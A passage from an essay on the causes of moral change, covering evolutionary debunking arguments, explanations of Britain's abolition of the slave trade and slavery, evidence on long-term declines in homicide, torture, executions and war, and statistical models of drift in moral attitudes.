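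Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, argues that using evolution to discredit partiality is self-defeating. The principle of equal concern gives people little guidance unless some things are good or bad for those they are concerned about, and utilitarians like Singer think that suffering is bad. But evolution explains that belief at least as well as it explains favouring one's children. Street gives the example of a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones, which would be unlikely to survive and reproduce. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. If Singer can defend that belief in some other way, an evolutionary origin is not enough to discredit partiality.

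*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) argues that selective debunking is incompatible with the sweeping arguments of Joyce and Street, which would leave no moral beliefs standing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use evolution to discredit only opposing views, but less of a problem for selective arguments based on local causes. A slaveholder who believed that his slaves were content was poorly placed to know, because they dared not complain. That discredits his belief without discrediting the belief that suffering is bad.

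Sweeping arguments don't help critics of modern values either. If the causes of moral beliefs discredit all of them, they also discredit the belief that the spread of liberal attitudes is a misfortune, so a critic can't defend that belief by saying that those attitudes are only the product of wealth and imitation. The same goes for Robin Hanson's wish that his descendants survive, which evolution easily explains. Street thinks her dilemma extends even to realism about reasons for belief. If so, a realist about those reasons would have trouble saying that anyone ought to give up a debunked belief.

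Critics of drift can adopt a view like Street's, on which values do not lose their authority because of where they came from. They can then regret a change because it conflicts with other things they care about. But defenders of the change can appeal to their own values in the same way, so the history of the change gives neither side an advantage.

### Histories that support what they explain

Learning where a value came from can also strengthen it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small group of people who need to share information. Someone up a tree can see a leopard that the others cannot, so they depend on her to look carefully and tell them honestly. Each would sometimes gain by lying, but if everyone were honest only when it benefited them, nobody could rely on anyone. The group does better if its members value truthfulness for its own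 sake. Someone who learns this has no reason to value truthfulness less, and may have a new reason to value it.

Williams's story is largely imaginary, so it explains why people need truthfulness rather than how any society came to value it. The story is also compatible with an unfair version of that value, for example one in which masters owe the truth to one another but not to their servants.

Williams also proposed a test for when a belief's history does discredit it. If people accept a justification for someone's power only because that power has made them accept it, their acceptance does not count in its favour. A clear example is a woman whose father, husband and priest have all taught her that women should obey men. The test also applies to modern beliefs, since liberal states teach their own values in schools. Beliefs pass it more easily where critics can publish their objections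 and pupils can later read them.

### Evidence about particular changes

Suppose two judges in Munich in 1690 have both stopped ordering torture. One saw a man confess under torture to a theft and later learned that someone else had committed it. The other wanted a promotion and noticed that his superiors no longer ordered torture. If torture had reliably produced true confessions, the first judge would probably have continued to use it, while the second would have stopped anyway. The debunking argument therefore works only against the second judge's belief. Evolution shaped both men alike, so no general theory of how morality evolved can distinguish them.

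Most historical changes involve both kinds of people. If the first judge wrote down what he saw and others believed him, their opinion still depended on evidence, even if they never examined it themselves. Their opinion didn't depend on evidence if they copied him because he was well connected. So besides tracing who was persuaded and by what, historians need to find out why everyone else followed, which surveys of beliefs before and after a change can't show.

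Showing that a new moral belief has poor origins gives no reason to return to the old one, whose origins may be equally poor. Suppose South Koreans stopped believing in filial duty because their neighbours did. Their grandparents may have believed in it because their own neighbours believed in it. Both generations would then need better grounds for their views, such as evidence about what old people need and what their children can give.

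## Why Britain abolished the slave trade and slavery

Historians have studied Britain's turn against slavery more closely than almost any other moral change. British ships carried off more than three million Africans, and Britain led the Atlantic slave trade when the campaign against it began in the 1780s. Within about fifty years Parliament had banned the trade and then slavery itself in most of the empire. Each of the main explanations of value change has been applied to this case, and the resulting accounts differ on facts that historians can check.

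### From Quaker meetings to emancipation

Quakers in Pennsylvania and nearby colonies began to question slaveholding in the 1680s, though many Quakers owned slaves. By 1776 the Philadelphia meeting was expelling members who would not give up their slaves. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker and teacher, took the argument to non-Quakers by sending pamphlets throughout the colonies and to England.

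In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. They did not campaign against slavery itself because they expected it to decline once planters could no longer buy captives from Africa. In 1792 the Commons received 519 petitions against the trade, with about 390,000 signatures, and voted to end it gradually, but the Lords let the measure lapse. By then, revolution had frightened many members. In August 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, had begun the rising that led to Haiti's independence in 1804.

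Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. An Act of 1833 ended slavery in the Caribbean, Mauritius and the Cape from August 1834, and applied to about 800,000 people. Parliament paid their owners £20 million, roughly 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. It paid the freed people nothing, and made most of them go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

### Whether slavery had stopped paying

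Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery helped finance British industry, and that industrialists later turned against slavery. In his account, the sugar colonies declined after American independence and survived on duties that kept foreign sugar out of Britain. Manufacturers wanted cheap sugar and wider markets, and no longer needed the colonies. Williams also thought that gluts of sugar explained the timing of both Acts. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Britain's rivals had suspected it of economic motives throughout the nineteenth century.

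Seymour Drescher tested the claim that the West Indies were in decline in *Econocide* (1977). He found that they had a larger share of British overseas trade just before 1807 than before American independence. British colonies supplied a little over a third of the sugar reaching North Atlantic markets in the late 1780s and more than half by 1805–06, partly because an uprising had ruined Saint-Domingue, their main competitor. Britain had also captured Trinidad and Dutch colonies in Guiana, where planters wanted labour to clear new land. Demand for captives continued after 1807, and ships carried more than two million of them to the Americas, mostly to Brazil and Cuba. The New York Review of Books cites Drescher's work in concluding that abolition generally went against economic self-interest.

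Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, says that in the 1970s this kind of research disproved the claim that profits were declining, but that Williams's point about the rise of free-market ideas has held up better. Some historians still defend more of his thesis. David Ryden, for example, argues that planters were producing too much sugar in the years before 1807 and that falling prices weakened their political position. This may have helped the bill pass, but a glut is a reason to stop buying labour for a few years, not to ban the trade permanently, as Parliament did.

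Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. That is evidence against the idea that slavery would have died out by itself, but Williams had claimed that *other* capitalists destroyed it. The problem with his claim is that manufacturers who wanted cheap sugar didn't need to free anyone in Jamaica. They only needed Parliament to remove the duties on foreign sugar. Parliament largely did this from 1846, when it began to equalize the duties and so let in sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil.

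National interest did help the campaign in 1806, when abolitionists supported a bill that stopped British traders from supplying captives to foreign colonies and presented it as a way to hurt France and its allies in wartime. The bill removed a large part of the trade before the main vote. The campaigners appealed to national interest where they could, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to end the trade.

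### Markets and responsibility

The historian Thomas Haskell gave capitalism a different role in two 1985 articles. He noted that most of us know strangers are starving abroad and could sell what we own, fly out and save one, yet we feel little guilt about their deaths. Haskell argued that people feel responsible for distant suffering only if they see themselves as causally involved in it and have a fairly ordinary way to prevent it. He thought markets fostered both, because a merchant who lived by contracts had to keep promises to people he seldom saw and consider the remote consequences of his actions.

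The sugar boycott of the 1790s fits this account well. In a 1791 pamphlet, William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or death by giving up sugar for 21 months. The calculation linked a British family's sugar to slavery on Jamaican plantations and gave the family an easy way to act. If Haskell is right, markets removed an obstacle to acting on concern for strangers rather than producing that concern.

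But the same habits of mind were just as useful to slave traders, who planned voyages a year or more ahead. The Dutch had also lived by credit and long-distance trade since the seventeenth century, yet they produced no comparable popular movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Haskell can reply that markets were necessary but not sufficient, in which case something else must explain why the British acted and the Dutch did not.

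### Why Britons acted in the 1780s

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown starts from the premise that people seldom act on their moral views. Many Britons who thought about the slave trade disliked it but regarded it as the way the world worked. He compares them to people today who know that meat production is cruel and eat meat anyway, as he told 80,000 Hours he does himself. He thinks the question to answer is why some people went beyond disapproving of the slave trade and organized against it.

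*Moral Capital* (2006) gives a mainly political explanation. American colonists who resisted Parliament's taxes appealed to their natural rights, and Benezet and other Quakers asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Few people in this quarrel intended to free slaves, but both sides had begun to treat slavery as somebody's fault, so opposing it became a sign of virtue.

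The quarrel was convenient for people in Britain, where few owned slaves. In 1772 a London court ruled that a master could not ship James Somerset, an enslaved man brought from America, out of the country against his will. Many took this to mean that English law did not recognize slavery at all. After Britain lost the American war, its elite spent several years asking what was wrong with the empire. According to the Revolution 250 Podcast's summary of Brown's thesis, abolition offered a way to recover the country's "moral capital".

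The antislavery campaign also suited people with other purposes. Evangelicals hoped to make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their own identity. Thomas Clarkson, the committee's most tireless organizer, was in his twenties and saw a chance to make his name. Brown doesn't think this made any of them insincere, because people bring their ambitions to the causes they join.

Kwame Anthony Appiah puts more weight on honour. In his account, Britons came to feel that slavery stained the nation's reputation. Working people also objected because slavery marked manual labour as degrading, and they wanted respect for their work. This helps to explain why so many artisans signed petitions about slavery on distant islands. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubts that the slave trade resembles Appiah's other cases, since critics could ridicule footbinding but could hardly have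 ended the slave trade that way. Honour must have worked in this case through shame, which people feel only about things they already think are wrong.

### Resistance by enslaved people

This section has so far focused on free people in Britain and America. Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks power biases moral judgement, gives much more credit to *contention*, in which enslaved people and their allies pressed claims that slaveholders could not ignore. Enslaved people had always run away, founded hidden settlements and sometimes rebelled. From 1791 governments found their resistance much harder to contain.

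The revolution in Saint-Domingue helped the British slave trade for a time, because it frightened Parliament and raised the profits of British planters. But Britain lost thousands of soldiers trying to seize the colony between 1793 and 1798, and abolitionists could argue that every new shipload of captives made a similar revolt more likely in Jamaica.

A large revolt began in Jamaica just after Christmas 1831. Tens of thousands of enslaved people, many of them followers of the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe, refused to work without wages, and some burned estates. The rebels killed about 14 white people, while soldiers and courts killed more than 500 black people. White colonists wrecked the chapels of missionaries they blamed for the revolt. Some of these missionaries returned to Britain and told large audiences what they had seen. Parliament passed the Emancipation Act about a year and a half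 after the revolt.

Planters had long claimed that their slaves were content and would not work if freed. A strike for wages was good evidence against both claims, so the revolt may have corrected some of the bias Anderson describes. It also gave ministers a simpler reason to act, because putting down another revolt would be costly. The compensation paid to slave owners suggests that the planters, at least, had not changed their minds. Brown notes that Parliament withdrew the right to own people but still treated the owners' claims as property it had to pay for.

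People who had escaped slavery also argued against it in print. Ottobah Cugoano, who was kidnapped by traders as a boy in what is now Ghana, published his attack on slavery in London in 1787. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ottobah Cugoano*, he blamed Parliament, the King and the Church of England, which earlier white abolitionists had typically avoided doing. But Brown says none of the leading abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves.

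Resistance by enslaved people explains the abolition of slavery in 1833 better than it explains the start of the campaign. More than 10,000 people in Manchester had petitioned against the slave trade by early 1788, three years before the uprising in Saint-Domingue. They may have known of earlier revolts, but enslaved people had revolted for as long as there had been plantations, so those revolts do not easily explain why the campaign began when it did.

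### Whether abolition could have failed

William MacAskill relies heavily on Brown to argue that slavery might still exist if not for the early abolitionists, but the two mean slightly different things by contingency. As Wyman-McCarthy observes, Brown stresses the unusual moment after the American war, while MacAskill stresses activists' choices.

Brown himself is wary of such counterfactuals. He told 80,000 Hours that the end of the slave trade and slavery was "very unlikely" from an eighteenth-century standpoint, but also that nobody can prove or disprove what would have happened otherwise. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he denies that modernization leads naturally to abolition, but says he is not calling abolition unlikely or highly contingent. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

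These statements are easier to reconcile if we separate the start of the movement from its success. Brown finds the start surprising because no earlier society had produced anything like it. He thinks success became far more likely once the campaign existed, though each victory depended on political changes that had little to do with slavery. The ministry of 1806 took office after William Pitt's death and happened to include several long-standing opponents of the trade. The Reform Act of 1832, passed for other reasons, widened the vote and weakened the planters' allies in Parliament.

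A small calculation shows why persistence matters so much. Britain held twelve general elections between 1790 and 1832. Suppose that each had only a one-in-five chance of producing a Parliament willing to act, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is

*1 − 0.8¹² = 0.93*.

Without a campaign, a sympathetic Parliament would have had no bill to pass. The end of slavery may therefore have been unlikely in 1750 but quite likely by 1790.

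Even if the campaign of the 1780s was a stroke of luck, that is not enough to support MacAskill's claim. Slavery would exist today only if no other movement or revolt had ended it in the two centuries since. Brown thinks it could have lasted well into the twentieth century, which is still short of the present.

Historians mostly agree with MacAskill that abolition was not inevitable. Wyman-McCarthy says almost all current scholarship at least implies this. But he also notes that recent research describes several overlapping movements, black and white, where older accounts described only one. That makes abolition look a little less dependent on any particular small group of people.

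Other critics object to what MacAskill leaves out. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill celebrates Benjamin Lay, an eccentric Quaker who staged protests against slaveholders, but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue. MacAskill's account also barely mentions war, revolt or the buying off of owners. He defends his focus by saying that he wanted to explain what was surprising about abolition, and that slaves resisting slavery is unsurprising. That is a reasonable way to look for contingency, but an unsurprising cause may still have been necessary for abolition.

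The essay *What We Owe the Past* argues that MacAskill dismisses Williams too quickly. It points out that he cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn calls his findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. The complaint about Blackburn seems fair, but it does not rebut Drescher's figures.

### Slavery's injustice as a cause

The political philosopher Joshua Cohen thinks that slavery ended partly because it was unjust. He made the case in *The arc of the moral universe* (1997) and reprinted it in a book that Blake (2012) reviews in *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*. In outline:

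1. Slavery was unjust because it conflicted with slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
2. For the same reason, slaves resisted it at great cost to their owners, and other people came to oppose it on moral grounds.
3. Resistance and opposition made slavery harder to preserve.
4. So the injustice of slavery is part of the explanation of its end.

Philosophers disagree about how to ask whether slavery would have ended anyway if it had not been unjust. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) summarizes an exchange in which Gilbert Harman held that people would make the same moral judgements whether or not those judgements were true. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that we cannot take away an act's wrongness without changing anything else. To imagine slavery without injustice, we have to imagine something like workers who chose their employer, kept their children and could leave. Cohen's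 theory, like Luco's, predicts that there would then have been fewer revolts and less material for campaigners to publish. Their diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, for example, showed 454 people packed into the hold.

Cohen's explanation passes this test, but too easily, because a practice without those features would not be slavery. A harder question is whether resistance has much to do with injustice, since a justly convicted thief also wants to get out of prison. But most people who hear the thief's complaint don't conclude that prisons should release all thieves, whereas many Britons who learned how slaves lived concluded that slavery should end. Cohen's explanation therefore has to include the moral opposition of outsiders as well as the resistance of slaves.

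Sturgeon suggested a test that compares places. He thought organized opposition arose in Britain, France and their current or former North American colonies because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America. This claim has some support. Spanish and Portuguese colonies freed slaves more often, and the Catholic Church let many slaves marry and bring complaints, though practice varied widely.

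The severity of slavery gave campaigners plenty to report, but opposition did not generally arise where slavery was worst. Barbados had a brutal sugar economy and many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, but few of them objected to slavery, and other colonists soon silenced those who did. Quaker abolitionism grew instead in Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small minority and society did not depend on them. The Dutch colony of Suriname was notorious for its cruelty, yet it provoked no mass movement in Amsterdam.

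Blake doubts that we can learn much about how long an institution will last from its injustice, because people are good at finding reasons to think their own institutions just. He also warns that an institution may survive under another name. Much of what was repugnant about American slavery returned under segregation. In the British colonies, "apprenticeship" kept most freed people at work for their old masters, and planters later brought in indentured labourers from India. These cases limit Cohen's conclusion but don't refute it, because no one in Jamaica in 1840 could sell a former slave's daughter, however poor the family was.

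Some philosophers think the word "unjust" adds nothing to the explanation. Leiter (2007), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, sees no reason to include moral facts in the best causal account of our experience. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, argues that moral properties are indispensable to some explanations. A historian can leave this dispute open, like the one between Luco and Hopster, because both sides can agree that people opposed slavery because of what owners did to slaves.

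### Timing and direction

The arguments against slavery were old. Roman lawyers had described it as contrary to nature, and in the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans. The idea of natural rights also long predated its use against the Atlantic slave trade. So the existence of good arguments cannot explain why Britons organized in 1787. The quarrel with America explains the timing much better, and the ministry of 1806 and the Reform Act help explain the dates of the two Acts.

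The events that explain when a change happened don't necessarily explain its direction. During the American quarrel, British writers accused the colonists of keeping slaves, and the colonists replied that the slaves came on British ships. These accusations damaged slavery's reputation only because both sides already thought there was something shameful about it. People thought so largely because of what slavery did to slaves, which is why campaigners spent so much effort on describing those effects.

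However, moral criticism did not move everyone in the same direction. By the 1830s leading politicians in the American South had stopped apologizing for slavery and were calling it a positive good. They had heard much the same arguments as the petitioners of Manchester, but had far more to lose by accepting them than most people in Britain, who lost nothing by signing a petition. The arguments seem to have persuaded mainly people whose interests did not conflict with them. Elsewhere, it took money or force to end slavery.

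Michael Huemer treats the spread of abolition to every country as evidence that people were recognizing a moral truth. But many of those countries did not reach the conclusion by themselves. After 1815 Britain used diplomacy and its navy against other nations' slave trades, and Brown goes only slightly too far in claiming that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. Vermont outlawed slavery in its 1777 constitution, and Haiti's slaves freed themselves while Britain was still the leading slave trader. Even so, the amount of imitation and pressure supports Hopster's objection to Huemer. Haiti is an especially useful case because abolition there owed so little to British opinion. People there ended slavery by fighting those who enslaved them, and they fought because of what slavery had done to them.

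## Whether cruelty has declined

The end of slavery was a change in conduct, which researchers can measure without asking people what they believe. Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence of almost every kind has declined, and he attributes this partly to better reasoning. The evidence of a decline varies greatly in strength across homicide, punishment, war and the treatment of animals.

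### Homicide

In 1278 royal judges in London reviewed 145 killings from the previous twenty-five years, two of which had followed a quarrel over a game of chess. If about 40,000 people lived in the city, the yearly rate was

*145 / (25 × 40,000) = 14.5 per 100,000*.

The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected nearly 400 local estimates of this kind and joined them to modern national statistics. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, gives these averages for Europe:

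| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

The European Union recorded about 3,900 homicides in 2023, a little under one per 100,000.

The early homicide figures are rough because the records are fragmentary. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) plots a later set of Eisner's estimates, each at the midpoint of the years it covers, which makes the line look more precise than the estimates are. But the known errors are either too small to explain the decline or make it look smaller. Medieval and early modern courts missed many killers, and in Amsterdam perhaps only one homicide in ten led to a trial. Later courts caught more, so rates based on court records probably understate the decline.

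Better medicine has also saved people who would once have died of their wounds. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day, and modern doctors could have saved most of them, which might have halved the homicide rate. However, doctors could do little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, and by then the average European homicide rate had already fallen to about a sixteenth of its fifteenth-century level.

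The cause of the decline in homicide is less certain than the decline itself. Eisner lists several possible causes: stronger states, the Protestant Reformation, modern individualism, and growing self-control, which the sociologist Norbert Elias thought people learned as states pacified daily life. He adds that researchers devised most of these explanations after seeing the figures. Homicide fell most steeply among the upper classes and in fights between men in public, and the decline came very late to some regions. In the early 1880s, the homicide rate per 100,000 people was 3.6 in the district of Milan and 45.1 in the district of Palermo.

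A change in values could explain this pattern, since men who no longer think an insult requires a violent response will fight less. Better law enforcement could also explain it. A man who can take his enemy to court has less need to stab him, whatever he thinks about honour, and his grandchildren may grow up thinking that only thugs settle quarrels with knives. In that case, the change in values would be real, but it would be a result of the decline in violence rather than its cause.

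### Torture and execution

Munich's courts were already using much less torture by 1690, long before Voltaire attacked it. The legal historian John Langbein offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a change in moral beliefs. In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), he points out that continental courts could sentence suspects to death only if they confessed or two eyewitnesses testified against them, so courts tortured suspects to get confessions. During the seventeenth century, courts gained lesser penalties, such as the galleys and the workhouse, that they could impose on weaker evidence, which made confessions less important.

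No European state now allows its courts to order torture, and more than 170 states have joined the 1984 UN convention against it. Secret torture is much harder to count. In 2014 campaigners said they had received reports of it from 141 countries over the previous five years.

The death penalty is better documented. In 1800 English law still prescribed death for about two hundred offences, including many thefts. Venezuela abolished the penalty for all crimes in 1863, and Štandard's *Amnesty Warns of Rising Use of Death Penalty* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of countries have now abolished it in law or practice. Yet Amnesty International's *Death sentences and executions 2025* records 2,707 executions in 2025, up from 1,518 in 2024, excluding the thousands Amnesty believes China carried out. The 2025 total was the highest Amnesty had recorded since 1981. Harris's *2025 recorded execution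 count highest since 1981* (2026) puts the 1981 figure at 3,191 or more.

These figures are compatible with a long decline, because a few governments can raise the total by themselves. Amnesty recorded executions in only 17 countries in 2025, close to the lowest number on record. According to Amnesty International USA's *Global* (2026), Iran executed at least 2,159 people, more than twice its 2024 figure, so it accounts for at least nine-tenths of the increase.

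### Foucault on punishment

The French philosopher Michel Foucault doubted that milder punishments were a sign of kindness. *Discipline and Punish* (1975) opens with the execution of Robert-François Damiens, who was torn apart by horses in Paris in 1757 for trying to kill the king. Foucault then quotes a timetable, written some eighty years later, that regulates young prisoners' day from the waking drum to the locking of their cells. He argues that reformers wanted "not to punish less, but to punish better".

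In Foucault's account, public executions were an unreliable way to control people. Crowds sometimes sided with the condemned, and savage laws were enforced so unevenly that many offenders expected to escape punishment. Prison, by contrast, controlled a person's behavior at every hour of the day. Foucault's model is the Panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching and would have to behave as if one always was. Schools, barracks and factories used similar methods of supervision.

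There is good evidence that control was one motive. In 1830 bankers from more than two hundred English towns asked Parliament to stop hanging forgers because juries were refusing to convict them. The bankers wanted a penalty that courts would impose. But this case also counts against Foucault, since the jurors had nothing to gain by letting forgers go. They seem to have thought death too harsh for the crime, and their reluctance made hanging ineffective.

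Well-meant reforms could also produce new cruelty. Quakers and other reformers in Philadelphia promoted solitary confinement as a humane way to make criminals reflect, and Eastern State Penitentiary opened in 1829 using this system. Charles Dickens visited in 1842 and judged its effect on the mind worse than any torture of the body. This supports Foucault's warning that punishment may look milder only because the suffering is out of sight.

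Foucault's theory fits less well with the timing of the change and with comparisons between countries. The historian Pieter Spierenburg found that unease about public executions grew slowly from the seventeenth century, well before the modern prison. And if imprisonment simply replaced execution as a means of control, countries without the death penalty should imprison more people. Germany, which abolished the death penalty in 1949, now holds about 70 prisoners per 100,000 people, while the United States, which still executes people, holds more than 500. Other differences between the two countries also matter, but the comparison makes it hard to believe that surveillance increased every time punishment became more merciful.

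### War

Pinker measures war by the risk to an average person, so he divides deaths by population. National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike* gives 70 war deaths per 100,000 people in nineteenth-century France, 60 in the first half of the twentieth century and 0.3 in recent years. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected that almost anything states do will seem to decline when divided by a population that has grown so fast. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) adds that dividing by world population assumes that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. The rate per person is the right measure of how safe people are, but a poor measure of how willing governments are to fight.

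The other dispute is about the "long peace", the decades since 1945 without another world war. A simple example shows why such a gap proves little. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports Braumoeller's finding that the past five centuries averaged two systemic wars each, meaning wars that engulf the major powers. That is a 2 per cent chance in any year. If the chance never changed, the probability of eighty years without such a war would be

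*0.98⁸⁰ = 0.20*.

If the yearly risk of war had stayed at 2 per cent after 1945, there would still be about a one in five chance of eighty years of peace. The probability would fall to 5 per cent, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after about 150 years. The eighty years are still some evidence that the risk has fallen. If it had halved to 1 per cent, the probability of eighty peaceful years would be 0.45. Someone who had thought the two levels of risk equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of about 69 per cent.

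Wars vary so much in size that trends are even harder to detect. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers, but the Second World War killed more than 16 million. Statisticians call such data *heavy-tailed*, because a few very large events dominate the total. Clauset imagines that Americans' heights followed the same kind of distribution, with the average unchanged. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could measure thousands of the short people and learn almost nothing about the tallest.

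Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Those that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average, but individual gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data neither support nor contradict a change. Elsewhere in the paper they claim to refute the idea that the world has become more peaceful, which is too strong because the evidence is too thin to rule out a decline.

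Clauset tested whether chance could explain the long peace. He counted 24 interstate wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths between 1823 and 2003, only five of which began after 1939. He then simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changed, and 62 per cent of them contained a 64-year stretch at least as quiet as the one after 1939. Such a stretch is more likely to appear by chance in this test because it can fall anywhere in the simulated history. For 64 years fixed in advance, one would expect about 8.5 large wars, and if they begin independently, the chance of five or fewer is roughly 15 per cent, which is still too high to show a decline. Clauset allows that the risk may have fallen somewhat, though not dramatically, and estimates that the pattern would have to last about another century to be convincing.

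Other methods give Pinker more support. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for dates at which the distribution of war deaths changed, without choosing the dates beforehand. They found changes around 1910, 1950 and 1994. The first two suggest that the era of the world wars was unusually violent. They also report that Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, rejected the hypothesis of no change after 1945 for some definitions of a large war. That test used deaths per head of world population, so its result depends partly on a measure that Braumoeller and Clauset criticize.

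Braumoeller tested separately how often states use force and how deadly their wars become. *Is war really disappearing?* (2013) describes how he allowed for the number of countries and whether each pair was in a position to fight, and found essentially no trend in the use of force over two hundred years. The many new states are small, weak and far apart, so they have fewer chances to fight but may be no less inclined to. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?* he says that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but that he found no decline in how deadly wars were.

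Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepted most of this but pointed to a hopeful sign. Apart from the fighting between Russia and Ukraine, there had been no interstate war since 2003, the longest such peace since before Napoleon. That peace did not last, and Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946, though it includes clashes much smaller than the wars Reiter had in mind. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, puts the 2025 total above 255,000.

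Uppsala's figures imply about 153,000 battle deaths in 2025, or 1.9 per 100,000 people. That is about six times the recent rate in National Geographic's article, but far below early twentieth-century rates. The return of wars between states is also worrying. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) found that civil wars tend to subside once they become very large, whereas wars between states can keep escalating.

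Even a proven decline in battle deaths would not show that people had turned against war. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) pairs battle deaths with how often the word "anti-war" appears in print, but it assumes that both changed at the same time for the same underlying reason. Nuclear weapons could have kept the great powers from fighting each other after 1945 even if their leaders' values had not changed.

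### Animals

Animals have gained more legal protection over the past two centuries. Britain's Parliament banned cruelty to cattle and horses in 1822. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012, and a 2022 British law recognizes octopuses and crabs as sentient. Pinker includes growing concern for animals in his account of declining violence.

People kill far more animals for food than they did in 1961. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counted roughly 8 billion land animals slaughtered for meat that year and more than 80 billion a year in the early 2020s, most of them chickens. The number per person rose from fewer than three to about ten, so population growth explains only part of the increase. Most of the chickens grow up in crowded sheds and die at a few weeks old. Fish are harder to count, but Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that fisheries catch between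 one and two trillion wild fish a year.

Whether cruelty has declined depends on whether animals count. If only humans do, the record of the last few centuries is mostly encouraging. But if killing a farm animal matters even one hundred-thousandth as much as killing a person, the eighty billion animals killed each year are equivalent to 800,000 human deaths, more than three times the number from organized violence in 2025. A defender of farming can reply that these animals would never have lived without it. That is a reasonable defence of farms where animals live well, but a weak defence of sheds full of birds bred to grow so fast that many can barely walk.

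### Conduct without a change in values

The fall in European homicide is well established, as is the decline of judicial torture and the death penalty across most of the world, despite the recent surge in executions in Iran. A lasting decline in war is unproven. Of the established declines, the fall in homicide is the weakest evidence of a change in values, because medieval law already treated killing as a serious crime and better policing could have reduced it. Wealth may have helped make punishment milder, since a poor state can afford a gallows more easily than a prison.

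The abolition of the death penalty is better evidence of a change in values, because legislators chose it deliberately and usually gave moral reasons. But the public's values had not always changed. When France abolished the death penalty in 1981, most French people told pollsters that they wanted to keep it.

Farming shows how far people's conduct can depart from their values. As incomes rose and new breeds, feeds and antibiotics made meat cheaper, people came to confine and kill ten times as many animals as in 1961, while passing laws that reflected growing concern for them. Hardly anyone would infer from this increase that people now care less about animals. Likewise, a fall in violence between people is not enough to show that they care more about one another.

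## Statistical tests of directed and random change in moral attitudes

People's conduct is a poor guide to their values, but since the 1980s large surveys have asked people in many countries what they think is right and wrong. Researchers can use the answers to test whether moral attitudes change at random or keep moving in one direction, and whether anything about an issue predicts which way opinion will move.

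### Chance copying in a large population

In the null model, neutral drift, every one of *N* people copies the opinion of one random person in each round. If a share *p* of them approve of divorce, chance will move that share in the next round by a typical amount (the standard deviation) of

*√(p(1 − p)/N)*.

For a country of a million people in which half approve, this is

*√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000,000) = 0.0005*,

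or 0.05 percentage points. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so after fifty rounds the typical change is still only about 0.35 points. By contrast, the share of South Koreans who accept a duty to support their parents fell by about thirty points in eighteen years. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so pollsters could not even detect drift on this scale.

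Copying errors therefore can't move a nation's opinion unless a few people have most of the influence. In *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*, Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) explain that *N* in such models is an "effective" population size, which may depend only weakly on the actual number of people when some are much better connected than others. For chance to move opinion by ten points in fifty rounds, *N* would have to be about 1,250. That might describe a country where everyone imitates the same thousand or so celebrities, though most people would call the resulting change fashion.

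Change can also be arbitrary if a shared shock, such as a war or a popular television series, pushes millions of people the same way at once. Accidents that affect people independently average out in a large population, but shared shocks do not. So if national values change arbitrarily, the cause must be fashion or shared shocks.

### Two tests for drift

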